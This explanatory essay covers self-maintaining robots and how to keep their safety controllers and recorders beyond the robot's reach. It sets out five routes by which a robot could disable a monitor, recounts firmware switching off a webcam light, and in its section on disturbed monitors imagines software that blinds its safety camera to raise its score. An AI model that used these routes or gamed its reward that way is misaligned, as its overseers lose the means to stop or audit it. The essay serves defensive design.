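# Robots That Maintain Themselves but Cannot Alter Their Own Monitoring

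## The parts of a robot and the problem of self-maintenance

A self-maintaining robot does some of its own upkeep, from fitting a fresh battery to replacing a worn arm or changing its own software. Engineers want such robots for places that people cannot easily enter. *Theory of Self-maintaining Robots* (Shi, 2021) starts from nuclear disposal sites, where radioactive contamination makes it undesirable to take a robot out for repair; space missions and some defence tasks create a similar demand. Warehouses may also come to need self-maintenance because of the number of robots in them. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to bring up to 1,000 humanoid robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). These robots will all need batteries, spare parts and updates.

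The people responsible for a robot rely on some of its parts to observe it, record what it does and stop it. Like the rest of the robot, these parts wear out, lose power and need new software, and they are often in its body, where it can reach them. A robot that can repair itself may therefore be able to disable or alter them, even if nobody intended it to have that ability.

### The parts that matter

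In its technical manual, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a typical industrial robot as a jointed mechanical arm, a control system, a hand-held programming device and a tool at the end of the arm. Dividing the robot into seven parts is more useful for the problem of self-maintenance.

Actuators are the motors that move the joints. Most are electric, though some robots use compressed air or hydraulic fluid. Sensors measure the robot itself and its surroundings. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, torque sensors measure the load on it, and cameras and laser scanners locate objects and people. The main computer takes in these measurements, plans the work and sends commands to the actuators. Any onboard AI model also runs on this computer. Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware. Many parts of a robot have their own firmware,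 since a camera or a motor drive usually contains a small processor.

The remaining three parts serve the people around the robot. The safety controller is a separate, simpler controller that enforces limits on speed, force and position and can stop the machine. The stop circuit is the wiring that lets the safety controller, or a person pressing a button, cut power to the actuators. The recorder stores sensor measurements and the main computer's commands so that people can reconstruct an event later, as investigators do with an aircraft's flight recorder.

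*Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, describes how the company developed the safety controller for Digit, its humanoid warehouse robot, in stages. When Agility reached the third generation, the only safety function was a remote stop button. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because a breakdown in communication could make the robot fall. So Agility put a safety controller on board, where it could step in if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. Agility also changed how Digit stops. In a category 1 stop, according to a company release on Business Wire, the actuators keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards, which matters for a machine that has to balance. Agility has still kept the robots it deploys behind physical barriers.

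Designers can choose how separate to make a safety controller. OSHA's manual defines a limiting device, which stops all robot motion at the edge of a permitted space, as "independent of the control program and the application programs". The chip maker NVIDIA puts its version, called a safety island, on the same computing module as the AI, but gives it its own inputs and outputs, power and clocks, physically isolated from the main computing area. The two arrangements may protect equally well against a software crash, but they may not protect equally well against a robot that can unscrew the whole module and fit another.

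### Kinds of self-maintenance

Self-maintenance comes in five kinds, which differ in how much of the machine the robot changes.

Servicing is routine upkeep that doesn't change the robot's design. The most common example is changing a battery, which commercial robots already do themselves. According to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), the company's humanoid robot Atlas walks to a charging station and swaps its own battery in about three minutes, and a battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting. UBTECH says its humanoid, Walker S2, also swaps its battery in three minutes, using both arms.

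A robot works around damage when it keeps operating with a broken part still in place. *Bioinspired soft robotics*, a 2023 review of robots made from flexible materials, distinguishes damage tolerance from recovery of function. A damage-tolerant robot keeps small, local damage from affecting its basic functions, for example by stopping a tear from spreading. Some of the materials also heal. One regained nearly all its original stiffness in 30 seconds under ultraviolet light.

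Replacing parts requires more of the robot. The *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) divides the job into detecting the failed module, ejecting it and inserting a spare, so a spare must be available. Shi makes replacement the main method of self-maintenance and has robots work in teams so that one can diagnose and repair another. In commercial practice, people still do most of this work. Boston Dynamics designed Atlas so that any limb can be replaced in under five minutes, but it offers training for this to its customers' maintenance staff. In September 2026, the Japanese company GMO unveiled a van for broken humanoids with an engineer on board (Ghoshal, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*, 2026).

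Unlike replacing a part with an identical one, rebuilding the body changes the robot's shape or size. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes robots that are built from simple modules and grow by taking in parts from other machines.

Changing software is the most far-reaching kind of self-maintenance, because software governs how the robot does all the other jobs. A robot can restore its software to a known earlier state or install software it has never run before. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on programs that rebuild themselves, treats these separately. It defines self-maintenance as removing a deviation from a target fixed before the repair begins. The experiments include repairs after local damage, an orderly shutdown and an abrupt kill. In all of them, the instructions on what to repair and the judgment of whether the result was wanted came from outside the program. That leaves a person in charge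 of the target. Once the program also chooses the target, a repair becomes hard to distinguish from a redesign.

Depth in this sense is a poor guide to how much a job endangers oversight. Swapping a battery is the shallowest job, but it can cut power to a recorder. The kinds also overlap in practice. A replacement joint contains firmware, so a robot that installs one also changes some of its own software.

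### Monitors and self-diagnosis

A monitor is a part that senses, records or stops the robot for the people who oversee it. The safety controller, the recorder, the stop circuit and any sensor they depend on are all monitors.

A robot also has to check itself to do its task. It must detect when a joint is overheating or a gripper has lost its hold, and OSHA notes that self-diagnosis greatly reduces the time a robot spends out of service. A joint's temperature sensor is used for self-diagnosis when the main computer reads it and slows the motor, but it becomes part of a monitor when the same reading goes to a recorder that an inspector will later examine. Whether a part is a monitor depends on how people use it, so nobody can identify a robot's monitors from the hardware alone.

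Cameras are a good example of the difficulty. A single camera in the robot's head can guide its hands towards a box and also supply the images that safety software uses to detect people nearby. The robot has good reason to clean and recalibrate that camera, and to replace it when it fails. Doing so means handling a part that protects people, but forbidding the work would defeat the purpose of self-maintenance.

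An accident in OSHA's manual illustrates the risk, although a human did the maintenance rather than the robot. A service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. Routine upkeep, without any tampering, had changed the sensor output that controlled whether the robot moved.

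Monitors can also be outside the robot. NVIDIA describes a system in which cameras around a loading area track workers and an automated forklift. While the forklift is inside a trailer and no worker is in the area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions, which would otherwise misidentify the trailer walls as obstacles and slow the forklift to a crawl. The system turns them back on when a worker enters the area. Industry thus has ordinary reasons to switch a monitor off, and a rule against ever doing so would be unworkable. It matters which part of the system controls the switch, and NVIDIA runs that decision on the safety island, away from the main AI computer.

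### Three reasons a monitor may be disturbed

Accidental faults are the most familiar reason. OSHA lists software errors, electromagnetic interference and mechanical wear among the sources of danger in robot installations. These faults aren't deliberate, so designers can guard against many of them with duplicate parts and automatic checks. For instance, NVIDIA's loading-area system checks its own cameras for blockage, lost connections and poor light, and switches back to the forklift's onboard safety functions if it detects any of these problems.

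An outside attacker deliberately chooses a robot's weak spot. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid robot security and sorted 39 known attacks and 35 defences into seven layers, from physical hardware through sensing and decision-making to interaction with people. They point out that humanoids often work where anyone can walk up to them, so an attacker need not break into a computer network first. They found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid at the time. Much of their evidence comes from laboratory work on other machines that share components with humanoids, such as industrial arms and drones.

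The robot's own controlling software can also disturb a monitor while pursuing its task. Software trained to maximise a score sometimes finds a way to raise the score without doing the job. Surve and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the trained program kept hitting bonus targets and never finished the race, and they imagine a household robot, rewarded for staying active near its charger, that spins on the spot. Suppose a warehouse robot is scored on how many boxes it moves, and its safety controller halts it whenever a camera detects a person. Any action that blocks the camera or leaves it badly aimed, without setting off a fault check, will raise the score. This can happen even if the software has no hostility towards its overseers and no concept of being overseen. The game and the imagined robot show only that the mechanism is possible, not how often a working robot would interfere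 with its camera.

This last possibility changes what a designer has to assume. A second camera guards well against a random failure, but it adds little protection if the same software can turn both cameras to the wall. Passwords and locked doors are meant to keep strangers out, but the main computer already has legitimate access to the robot's systems and controls a pair of arms. An attacker who takes over the main computer gains the same access and control, so a monitor that can withstand the robot's own software will also withstand much of what an outsider could do through the robot.

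### Hashes, keys and signatures

Many protections against deliberate or software-driven changes depend on showing where a piece of data came from and that it is unaltered. OSHA recommends a simple form of this check, in which employers compare checksums, short numbers computed from a robot's safety settings, to see whether the settings have changed since the last inspection.

A cryptographic hash is a stronger kind of checksum that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one byte or many gigabytes, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains. Changing a single bit of the input gives a radically different result. The US standards agency NIST also asks that it be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs that produce the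 same hash.

A hash alone is no evidence of where a file came from, because anyone who alters the file can compute a new hash for it. A digital signature provides that evidence using a pair of matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps one key secret and makes the other public. To sign a software update, the manufacturer computes the update's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. The robot receives the update and the signature, computes the hash itself, and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. According to NIST's signature standard, anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.

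A valid signature is evidence that somebody with the secret key approved exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that only authorized people have the key. A robot that held the manufacturer's secret key could approve its own updates, and a robot that could overwrite the stored public key could make someone else's signature pass as the manufacturer's. Signing files therefore replaces the problem of protecting every file with that of protecting a few keys and the device that checks the signatures.

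### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical two-armed robot moves boxes in a warehouse. It swaps its own battery, replaces its own camera and joint modules (each a motor with its gears, sensors and firmware in one housing), and installs software updates. It also has a safety controller, separate from the main computer, and a recorder in a sealed housing. Commercial robots already swap their own batteries. Replacing its own joints would go further than Atlas, whose limbs people change, but a body that people can repair in five minutes is a plausible place to start. Each of the robot's maintenance jobs brings it close to a monitor.

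| Job | Kind of self-maintenance | Where it comes close to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the battery | Servicing | The safety controller and recorder may run on the same battery |
| Replacing a joint module | Replacing parts | The safety controller may rely on the module's sensors to enforce its limits |
| Replacing the camera | Replacing parts | The camera that guides the hands may also detect people |
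| Installing an update | Changing software | The update may contain firmware for the safety controller or the recorder |

People could keep all four jobs for themselves, but then they would have to get to every robot whenever something wears out. They could also hand over all four and trust the robot with its own oversight. The practical question is which of the jobs people can give the robot without also giving it reach over the safety controller and the recorder, meaning the ability to write to them, cut their power, feed them false data, physically handle them or change who controls them.

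## What robots can repair and rebuild by themselves

No existing robot does all the jobs of the hypothetical warehouse robot, but researchers and companies have demonstrated something close to each of its physical repairs. In many of these demonstrations, people chose the robot's movements, supplied the spare part or pointed out what was wrong. Replacing a part under remote control shows that a robot's hardware can do the job, but not that its software could have decided on the repair and carried it out alone.

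### Robot metabolism

Engineers at Columbia University built the modular robots mentioned earlier, which can take in new parts and shed broken ones. *Robot Metabolism* sets two conditions for calling this a metabolism. The robot must grow on its own or with help only from other robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts from outside.

The building block is a bar-shaped module called a Truss Link, which weighs 280 g and can extend from 28 cm to 43 cm. Two motors move its ends in and out independently. Each end holds a magnetic sphere that turns freely, so two links can snap together from a wide range of angles. A link detaches by contracting fully, which pulls the magnet back inside its shell. Every link has its own batteries, processor and Wi-Fi connection, and the magnets carry no power or data between links. A pyramid made of links moves by shifting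 its weight until it topples. The engineers calculated that this requires links that lengthen by more than 41.5%, and theirs lengthen by 53%.

The main experiment used seven links on a sloping, carpeted course 3.9 metres long. Six of them formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded until its tail met its tip, forming a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, a form the engineers call a ratchet tetrahedron. Each new shape could do more than the last. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, a triangle can steer around an obstacle, and a tetrahedron can topple onto one.

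In all the physical experiments, a human operator controlled the modules from a keyboard, either moving selected links directly or starting scripts that ran a fixed series of movements without feedback. The operator also needed practice. The team kept adjusting the course over 37 attempts at folding the diamond into a tetrahedron, and first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

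To find out how likely these shapes were to form without an operator, the team ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each in which the links received random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of them, partly because the starting positions favoured it, but the tetrahedron never appeared. *Robot Metabolism* argues that it would have formed with more runs and more time. That may be right, but it would not show that a robot can build the shape when it needs to.

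Adding the seventh link made the tetrahedron 66.5% faster down a 10-degree slope. The steps themselves became shorter, as the team's measurements show:

| Shape | Distance per crawling cycle | Time per cycle | Resulting speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 0.2674 body lengths | 36 seconds | 0.0074 body lengths per second |
| Ratchet tetrahedron | 0.1979 body lengths | 16 seconds | 0.0124 body lengths per second |

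The ratchet tetrahedron covers about 26% less ground per cycle than the plain tetrahedron, but it completes two and a quarter cycles in the time the plain one takes for one. Both have a body length of 24.5 cm, so the ratchet tetrahedron moves at roughly 18 cm a minute and the plain one at roughly 11. The ratchet tetrahedron's distance per cycle also varies much more, with a standard deviation of 0.1494 body lengths against 0.0063, because it tends to turn away from the slope as it walks. The team left out stretches of video in which a robot got stuck, so the 66.5% speed advantage applies only to walking without such failures.

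Two further experiments dealt with damage. In one, the robots crawled off a 30 cm ledge, broke apart on landing and tried to regain their shape. A diamond with a tail split into a triangle and a star, and the operator took about four minutes to steer them back together. Other attempts failed, some because links rolled away down the ramp.

In the other experiment, a ratchet tetrahedron replaced a dead link. Each link's software makes the link contract and let go when its battery runs too low, which the engineers compare to programmed cell death. The robot first attached itself to a spare link lying on the course. Its dead walking stick then contracted, dropped off and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare and was walking with it a little over six minutes into the recording. It could not have picked up the spare without the slope.

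### Detecting, ejecting and replacing a module

The *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* notes that modular robots that repair themselves by detecting, ejecting and replacing a failed module usually carry redundant modules. If the modules are identical, any one can replace any other. The Columbia robot went through all three steps, but only when a link's battery was running down, which each link detects by measuring its own battery voltage. A link uses its motors to let go, so one with a jammed motor could not release itself this way. The robot also depended on its operator for the replacement step.

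*Decoding Modular Reconfigurable Robots* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces modular robots back to CEBOT in 1985, whose units could approach one another, connect and separate. In 1998 a robot rebuilt itself in three dimensions, and in 2018 the ModQuad project used flying modules.

Failure is harder to handle in the air, because a structure made of joined drones has to stay up while it repairs itself. *TransforMARS* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) plans such repairs around the controllability margin. The working rotors can together produce a certain range of lift and turning forces. To hover, the structure needs that range to include lift equal to its weight with no net turning force. The margin is the distance from this combination to the edge of the range. If the combination lies outside the range, the margin is negative and the structure can no longer be kept stable.

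The planner first searches for the arrangement of working and faulty drones that has the largest margin. A drone that has failed completely can't fly to its new place, so the planner searches for the smallest group of healthy drones that can carry it while keeping a positive margin. It then moves any drones that block the route, sends the group to its destination and fills the remaining gaps. In one simulation, a two-by-three structure with two faulty drones rearranged itself in four steps without losing control. For a three-by-three structure with one faulty drone, the method needed about 36% fewer dockings and undockings than an earlier method. It needed 17% more than the same research group's previous planner, but that planner can handle only one fault in a rectangular structure.

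TransforMARS covers only part of self-repair. Its planner takes a list of faulty drones as input, so something else has to detect them. It then moves a faulty drone to a less harmful position instead of replacing it. In the physical test, nine small drones flew the planned paths without docking. Huang and colleagues explain that existing docking and separation mechanisms become noticeably unstable after a single use, and that nobody has yet reported this kind of aircraft successfully reconfiguring itself in the real world.

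Serious damage to a modular spacecraft may cut its modules off from one another, so they could not rely on a central planner. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (Sikka, Shen and Mou, 2026) gives every module the same local rules. A module treats a neighbour as failed when the neighbour's regular signal stops, and passes on a message giving the direction of the failure. Modules that receive the message move towards the gap, but only if their own neighbours would stay connected without them. Afterwards, each module tries to retrace its moves to restore the original shape.

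The team tested these rules only in simulation, with structures of up to 160 modules and 500 trials for each condition. In the hardest case for branching structures, 30% of the 160 modules failed at random positions. The largest connected piece contained about 26% of the surviving modules just after the damage and about 93% after the repair, but all the surviving modules reconnected in only about 1% of trials. When the same number of failures was concentrated in one place, they all reconnected in 20% of trials, because the damage left a single hole and fewer scattered fragments. Retracing the moves improved the shape by only about 0.8 percentage points on average.

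Unlike the Columbia robot, modules that follow these rules need no human operator. The surviving modules gather into a smaller body without using spare parts. That may well be enough to keep a spacecraft working when nobody can visit it.

### Working around damage

A damaged robot without spare parts can also change how it uses its body. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, describes a four-legged robot that learned the structure of its own body. It moved its motors, built a model that explained the resulting sensor readings, and used the model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model without being told what was missing and found another way of walking.

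Antoine Cully and colleagues showed in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015) that a robot can recover from damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot was damaged, their software built a large collection of promising ways to move. After the damage, the robot tried some of these, using each result to choose the next, until one worked well enough. A legged robot with damaged, broken or missing legs adapted in less than two minutes.

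Both robots recovered by themselves, unlike the Columbia modules. The robots' damage remains, however, so the method fails when too little of the body still works.

Self-healing materials repair damage only in the material itself, so healing a soft finger does not fix a broken motor or sensor inside it. Some materials heal only if the broken surfaces touch, and some need heat or light from outside. The material mentioned earlier needed ultraviolet light, which a person or another machine has to provide unless the robot carries its own lamp.

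### Robots that use tools on themselves

To repair its own motor or sensor, a robot usually has to use tools to open up part of its body. Researchers at the University of Tokyo taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, to tighten its own screws. Ackerman (2019), in *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves*, reports that they gave the robot design data with the exact position of every screw. Where there was room, the robot could turn a screw by rotating its wrist continuously. Where space was tight, it had to use an Allen key, turning it a little, letting go and gripping it again. Murooka, the lead researcher, works on planning such changes of grip, which a robot also needs when its joints reach their limits or it doesn't have enough hands.

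The PR2 had trouble knowing when to make the repair because it could not directly detect which screw was loose. It could detect that its posture no longer matched its digital model, which indicated that something was wrong but not where. It could also check its screws from time to time, or a person could point at the loose one and the robot would work out which screw was nearest the finger. It would need a second robot to tighten the screws it could not reach. The PR2 also used its new skill to redesign itself, screwing on hooks so that it could carry more.

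The best-known repair by a robot in space involved much more human help. Dextre is a two-armed Canadian robot on the International Space Station. It forms a single servicing system with a mobile base and the station's large robotic arm, Canadarm2. In May 2014 the Canadian Space Agency (2014) announced that Dextre would perform "the first robotic self-repair in space" by replacing cameras on the arm and the base. This counts as self-repair only if we treat the three machines as one robot, because Dextre was not working on its own body.

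The Canadian Space Agency's *Robot, heal thyself* (2014) describes a plan for Dextre to replace a camera near the arm's elbow that still worked but gave hazy images. Dextre would move it to a less critical place on the mobile base, then collect a new camera from an airlock and fit it at the elbow. The place on the base was free because, according to Tech Briefs' *International Space Station Robotics*, a camera there had failed in 2012 and spacewalking astronauts had removed it in 2013.

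The agency published both announcements before the main work. Tech Briefs describes the completed job as ground-controlled. Universe Today's *Space Robot Fixes Itself, Takes Selfie As Funny Livetweet Happens* reports that ground controllers fitted the new camera on 27 May, one of the two main days the agency had scheduled for the work. The station's crew had put the camera in the airlock. People therefore found the fault, supplied the part and controlled the robot, though using Dextre spared an astronaut a spacewalk.

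### What humanoids do in late 2026

Battery swapping is the only repair-like job that commercial humanoids do from start to finish. Electronics For You's *Humanoid Robot Swaps Batteries Autonomously to Cut Downtime* describes how Boston Dynamics' Atlas detects that its battery is low, replaces it, and returns to its task. Boston Dynamics says a battery charges in an hour and a half, so a spare can be ready before the one in use runs out, even with heavy lifting.

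UBTECH announced the same ability for its Walker S2 on 17 July 2025, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025). The robot has two batteries and can run on one while it changes the other, so it never has to shut down. UBTECH says Walker S2 also decides whether to swap or recharge, depending on how urgent its work is. The company unveiled a successor, Walker S3, on 29 November 2026. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that its batteries can also be changed while it runs, which does not necessarily mean that the robot changes them itself.

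*Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the S1, a humanoid from the Chinese robot maker Galbot, also changes its own battery and works for up to eight hours. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries*, expects Samsung to show a humanoid at the CES trade fair in 2027 that can swap its two battery packs in ten minutes. As of early December 2026, this is a press report about a coming product, so it adds little to the evidence from Atlas and Walker S2.

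Most of that evidence comes from the manufacturers, who report how long a successful swap takes. A customer would also want to know how often swaps fail and what happens to the robot when they do.

Companies had good reasons to start with the battery. It sits in a known place, makers can design its connectors for a robot's hands, and a simple measurement shows when it needs changing. A broken joint has none of these advantages, and it may be in the arm needed for the repair. The most advanced commercial humanoids can therefore keep themselves powered for a whole shift, but when something breaks they still depend on people, such as a customer's trained staff or the engineer in GMO's van.

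### Which repairs come near a monitor

Dextre's replacement of the elbow camera is the clearest case of a robot handling a monitor. The camera helped people supervise the machine by giving operators what the Canadian Space Agency called "critical views of the robotic arm's movements". Replacing it did not weaken oversight, because ground controllers were in charge throughout and began testing the new camera once it was installed. A robot doing the same job alone would control both when the old camera was removed and when the new one came into use. People would also have to know that the new camera was genuine, which is part of the problem of checking replacement parts.

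A robot that can use a screwdriver on its own body, like the PR2, can turn any screw within reach, including those that hold a monitoring recorder's cover in place. Its designers could leave those screws out of the data they give it. The robot would then lack instructions for finding them, but its arms and tools could still turn them.

Battery swapping needs much less dexterity but affects every part that draws on the battery. Walker S2's second battery keeps the robot running during a swap, and a recorder on the same supply could keep running too. On a robot with one battery and no backup, each swap would leave a gap of a few minutes in the recording, and an inspector would have to determine whether anything other than ordinary maintenance happened during it.

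In modular robots, the rule for deciding which module has failed can threaten monitoring. If a module contained a recorder, ejecting it would also eject the record. Under the spacecraft rules, a module counts as failed once its signal stops, so if a working recorder lost its radio link, its neighbours would rearrange themselves without it. Even a camera module that survived could end up facing the wrong way, because these repairs restore so little of the original shape. Sikka and colleagues were not designing for oversight, and their modules are interchangeable. A designer who wanted monitors in such a body would have to exempt some modules from the repair rules.

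Software that works around damage can affect a monitor without the robot physically touching it. A robot that revises its model of its own body interprets readings from its joint sensors and other sensors, and it may correctly conclude that a sensor is broken. If the safety controller takes its measurements from the main computer, that conclusion could also change the measurements it receives. A new gait may also put loads on the joints that the engineers who set the safety limits never considered. The robot therefore needs to be free to revise its movement model, while the safety controller keeps its own sensor connections and limits.

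Self-healing materials pose the least difficulty because they act only where the damage is and involve no tools or changes to the robot's software. Healed skin could still cover a broken sensor, so someone would have to test the sensor separately.

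## When a monitor is out of a robot's reach

The warehouse robot's recorder may have its own housing and processor but still depend on the robot for power. Computer scientists and safety engineers have spent decades working out what it takes to keep one part of a system properly separate from another. Computer scientists wanted to protect shared computers from hostile users, while safety engineers wanted a plant's emergency systems to keep working when its ordinary controls failed.

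### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. In a plan for the Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) found that the machines of the time gave limited protection against accidents and virtually none against a user who deliberately tried to break in. Their operating systems had unrestricted access to memory and contained 100,000 instructions or more. Nobody could check all of that code, and a mistake in it could let a user take control of the whole machine.

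James Anderson, whose company wrote the plan, built his solution around a component called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. It also checks the kind of access, since a user may have permission to read a file but not to change it. Anderson set three conditions for any hardware and software that does this job:

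- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every program has to go through it every time, including the operating system.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

Anderson thought the need for tamper-proofing was self-evident, and he counted alteration by hand as well as by a program. Guards and locked doors could keep most people away from the machines at an Air Force computer centre, but they don't help with a robot whose arms are always next to its own parts.

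Of the warehouse robot's monitors, the safety controller is the most like a reference monitor, because it can block what the main computer tries to do. It meets the "every time" condition only if the main computer has no other path to the motors, such as a service port for calibrating a new joint. A recorder doesn't approve or block anything, so its version of the condition is that every event people may later want to examine must reach it.

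The size condition is hardest to meet for monitors that use AI. Engineers can thoroughly test a controller that compares a joint's speed with a fixed limit, but not a neural network that detects people in camera images, because the network has too many possible inputs. Designers can use a small component to make the final decision to stop the robot, but that decision is only as good as the detection it relies on.

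Anderson also explained that a reference monitor is only the core of a secure system. It relies on other parts to identify users and to maintain the list of what each may do. Someone who can rewrite that list can change what the monitor allows without altering the monitor itself.

### The separation kernel

Within a decade, designers had built several systems around a security kernel, a small piece of software that enforces one set of rules on everything else in the computer. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that exceptions to these rules were undermining the systems. For example, the program that manages a shared printer has to read files at every level of secrecy and delete them after printing, but the kernel's rules forbid a program with access to the most secret files from deleting less secret ones. Designers therefore let such programs break the rules.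 People then had to check each of these programs as well as the kernel, and nobody had a good account of what to check for.

Self-maintenance creates the same kind of exception. If the warehouse robot's update program is allowed to install firmware on the safety controller, it can do what the separation was meant to prevent, so it needs as much checking as the safety controller itself.

John Rushby proposed thinking of a secure system as a set of separate machines, each with one job, joined only by a few known communication lines. His example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. One component receives readable messages from a computer, another sends encrypted messages to the network, and a cryptographic unit sits between them. The first two must also exchange some unencrypted information, such as addresses. This travels on a second line, where a simple program called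 a censor checks that nobody is using it to smuggle out readable messages. Only the censor's software needs checking, because the software in the other two components has no other way to pass messages on.

Separate machines cost money and take up space, so Rushby also described how to get the same protection on one processor. A separation kernel is a small program that gives each component an environment it can't distinguish from its own machine, connected to the others only by permitted channels. To check that there are no hidden channels, engineers remove the permitted ones on paper and try to prove that the components are then completely isolated.

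The proof rests on six conditions. Suppose the robot's main computer and its recorder share a processor. Let X be the state of everything in the processor and its memory, and let M(X) and R(X) be the parts of that state visible to the main computer and the recorder. The processor carries out an operation for the main computer, and the overall state changes from X to Y. With the permitted channels cut, two of the conditions are:

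R(Y) = R(X)

M(Y) = f(M(X))

Here f is the operation the main computer would carry out on a machine of its own. The equation for R means that nothing the main computer does can alter the recorder's part of the state. The equation for M means that the main computer's result depends only on its own part of the state, so no information leaks to it from the recorder. The other four conditions apply the same idea to input and output devices and to the choice of the next operation.

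Rushby illustrated the approach with a kernel built by Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, which took up about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each component a fixed block of memory and banned direct memory access, a common way for devices to read and write memory without passing through the processor's protections. Each component ran until it released the processor. A component that never did so would have blocked the others, but Rushby called this a reliability problem, not a security problem, because the whole system served a single purpose.

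A robot's safety controller can't stop the arms in time if it has to wait for the main computer to hand over the processor, even if its memory is perfectly protected. It needs power and either a guaranteed share of the processor's time or its own processor. The mathematics of separation covers only what happens inside a running computer, so it doesn't cover physical parts such as a battery connector.

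### Independence in safety engineering

A chemical plant normally has one system to control temperature and pressure and another to shut the process down when something goes dangerously wrong. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for such shutdown systems, the two are normally separate. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety, explains that separation reduces the chance that a single cause or design mistake will disable both. The group wrote its guidance because combined control and safety systems could weaken this separation, and it wanted plant owners to know what to ask when buying them.

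For reactor instruments, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses one criterion for the independence of the protective system and another for its separation from the control system. A reactor could, for example, have two shutdown channels that are well separated from its controls but run through the same cable tray, where one fire could destroy both.

Engineers value independence between a control system and a safety system because it makes both less likely to fail together. If each fails on one demand in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one demand in 10,000. This calculation doesn't hold if something can disable both systems. In a self-maintaining robot, the main computer may be able to, since it controls the robot's work and can also unplug the safety controller.

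Safety engineers look for anything that two systems share, including a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew. Computer scientists also assume that someone will deliberately exploit whatever the systems share. A monitor on a self-maintaining robot has to withstand both accidental failures and deliberate exploitation of anything it shares with the robot.

### A definition and five routes

A monitor is out of a robot's reach if the robot's main computer cannot change how well the monitor does its job, whether through software, the robot's arms or other machines it controls. The only exceptions are changes made through channels that people have deliberately allowed and can check.

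The exception is necessary because a completely isolated monitor would be useless. A recorder has to receive the main computer's commands to store them. The robot's movements also change a monitor's readings, as they should. If the robot raises an arm and the safety controller measures a raised arm, the monitor is working. The definition rules out actions that make the monitor wrong, stop it from reporting or leave it unable to act.

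Rushby pointed out that two programs can communicate only through something they both use, such as a location in memory. The same reasoning applies to a robot's body, where the shared thing may also be a battery or a camera. This gives a robot five possible routes to its monitor.

| Route | What the robot and the monitor share | What may happen to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Memory or a data connection | It runs altered software or loses its records |
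| Power | A battery, cable or charger | It stops, perhaps for only a few minutes |
| Data | A sensor, or the scene in front of one | It works correctly but on misleading measurements |
| Physical handling | The space that the robot's arms can reach | The robot covers, moves, damages or replaces it |
| Settings and authority | A switch, an account or a key | It enforces the wrong limits or accepts commands from the wrong party |

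A monitor can be protected from some of these routes and exposed to others, so calling it "separate" means little unless the designer says which routes are closed. A recorder that is out of reach today may also come within reach later, if the robot gets a longer tool, a new skill or a second robot to work with.

### Writing to the monitor

Many laptops have a small light beside the camera that comes on when the camera does. This very simple monitor has exposed surveillance. In 2008 the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave students MacBooks with remote-administration software. Over the next 18 months, officials captured more than 30,000 images through the cameras. The first sign was the green light, which came on briefly with every picture.

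People assumed that software could not control the light. Apple had wired it to the signal that takes the camera's image sensor in and out of standby, so that the sensor could not deliver pictures while the light was off. Even people who spied on others through webcams told each other on one hacking forum that nobody could disable the light because it was part of the hardware.

*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that this was wrong for the built-in cameras that Apple used in several iMac and MacBook models until roughly 2008. The wiring worked as designed, but firmware on the camera's own processor controlled how the sensor responded to the standby signal. Any program on the computer could replace that firmware without administrator rights, and the camera could then record with the light off. The light's reliability depended on firmware that was not tamper-proof and that nobody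 had thought of as protecting anyone.

Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway reported the flaw to Apple in July 2013. Apple's staff followed up several times but did not tell them of any plans to fix it. The researchers released their own software, which stopped ordinary programs from replacing the firmware, though a program with administrator rights could still get around it. New firmware would not have solved the problem, because the camera's chip handled replacement requests itself and no firmware could refuse them.

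Brocker and Checkoway recommended that future cameras control the light entirely in hardware, for instance by having one line switch both the light and the sensor's power. They also wanted the camera to store its firmware permanently, to refuse unauthorised replacements and to check a digital signature on every update. They did not say whether Apple's later cameras were secure.

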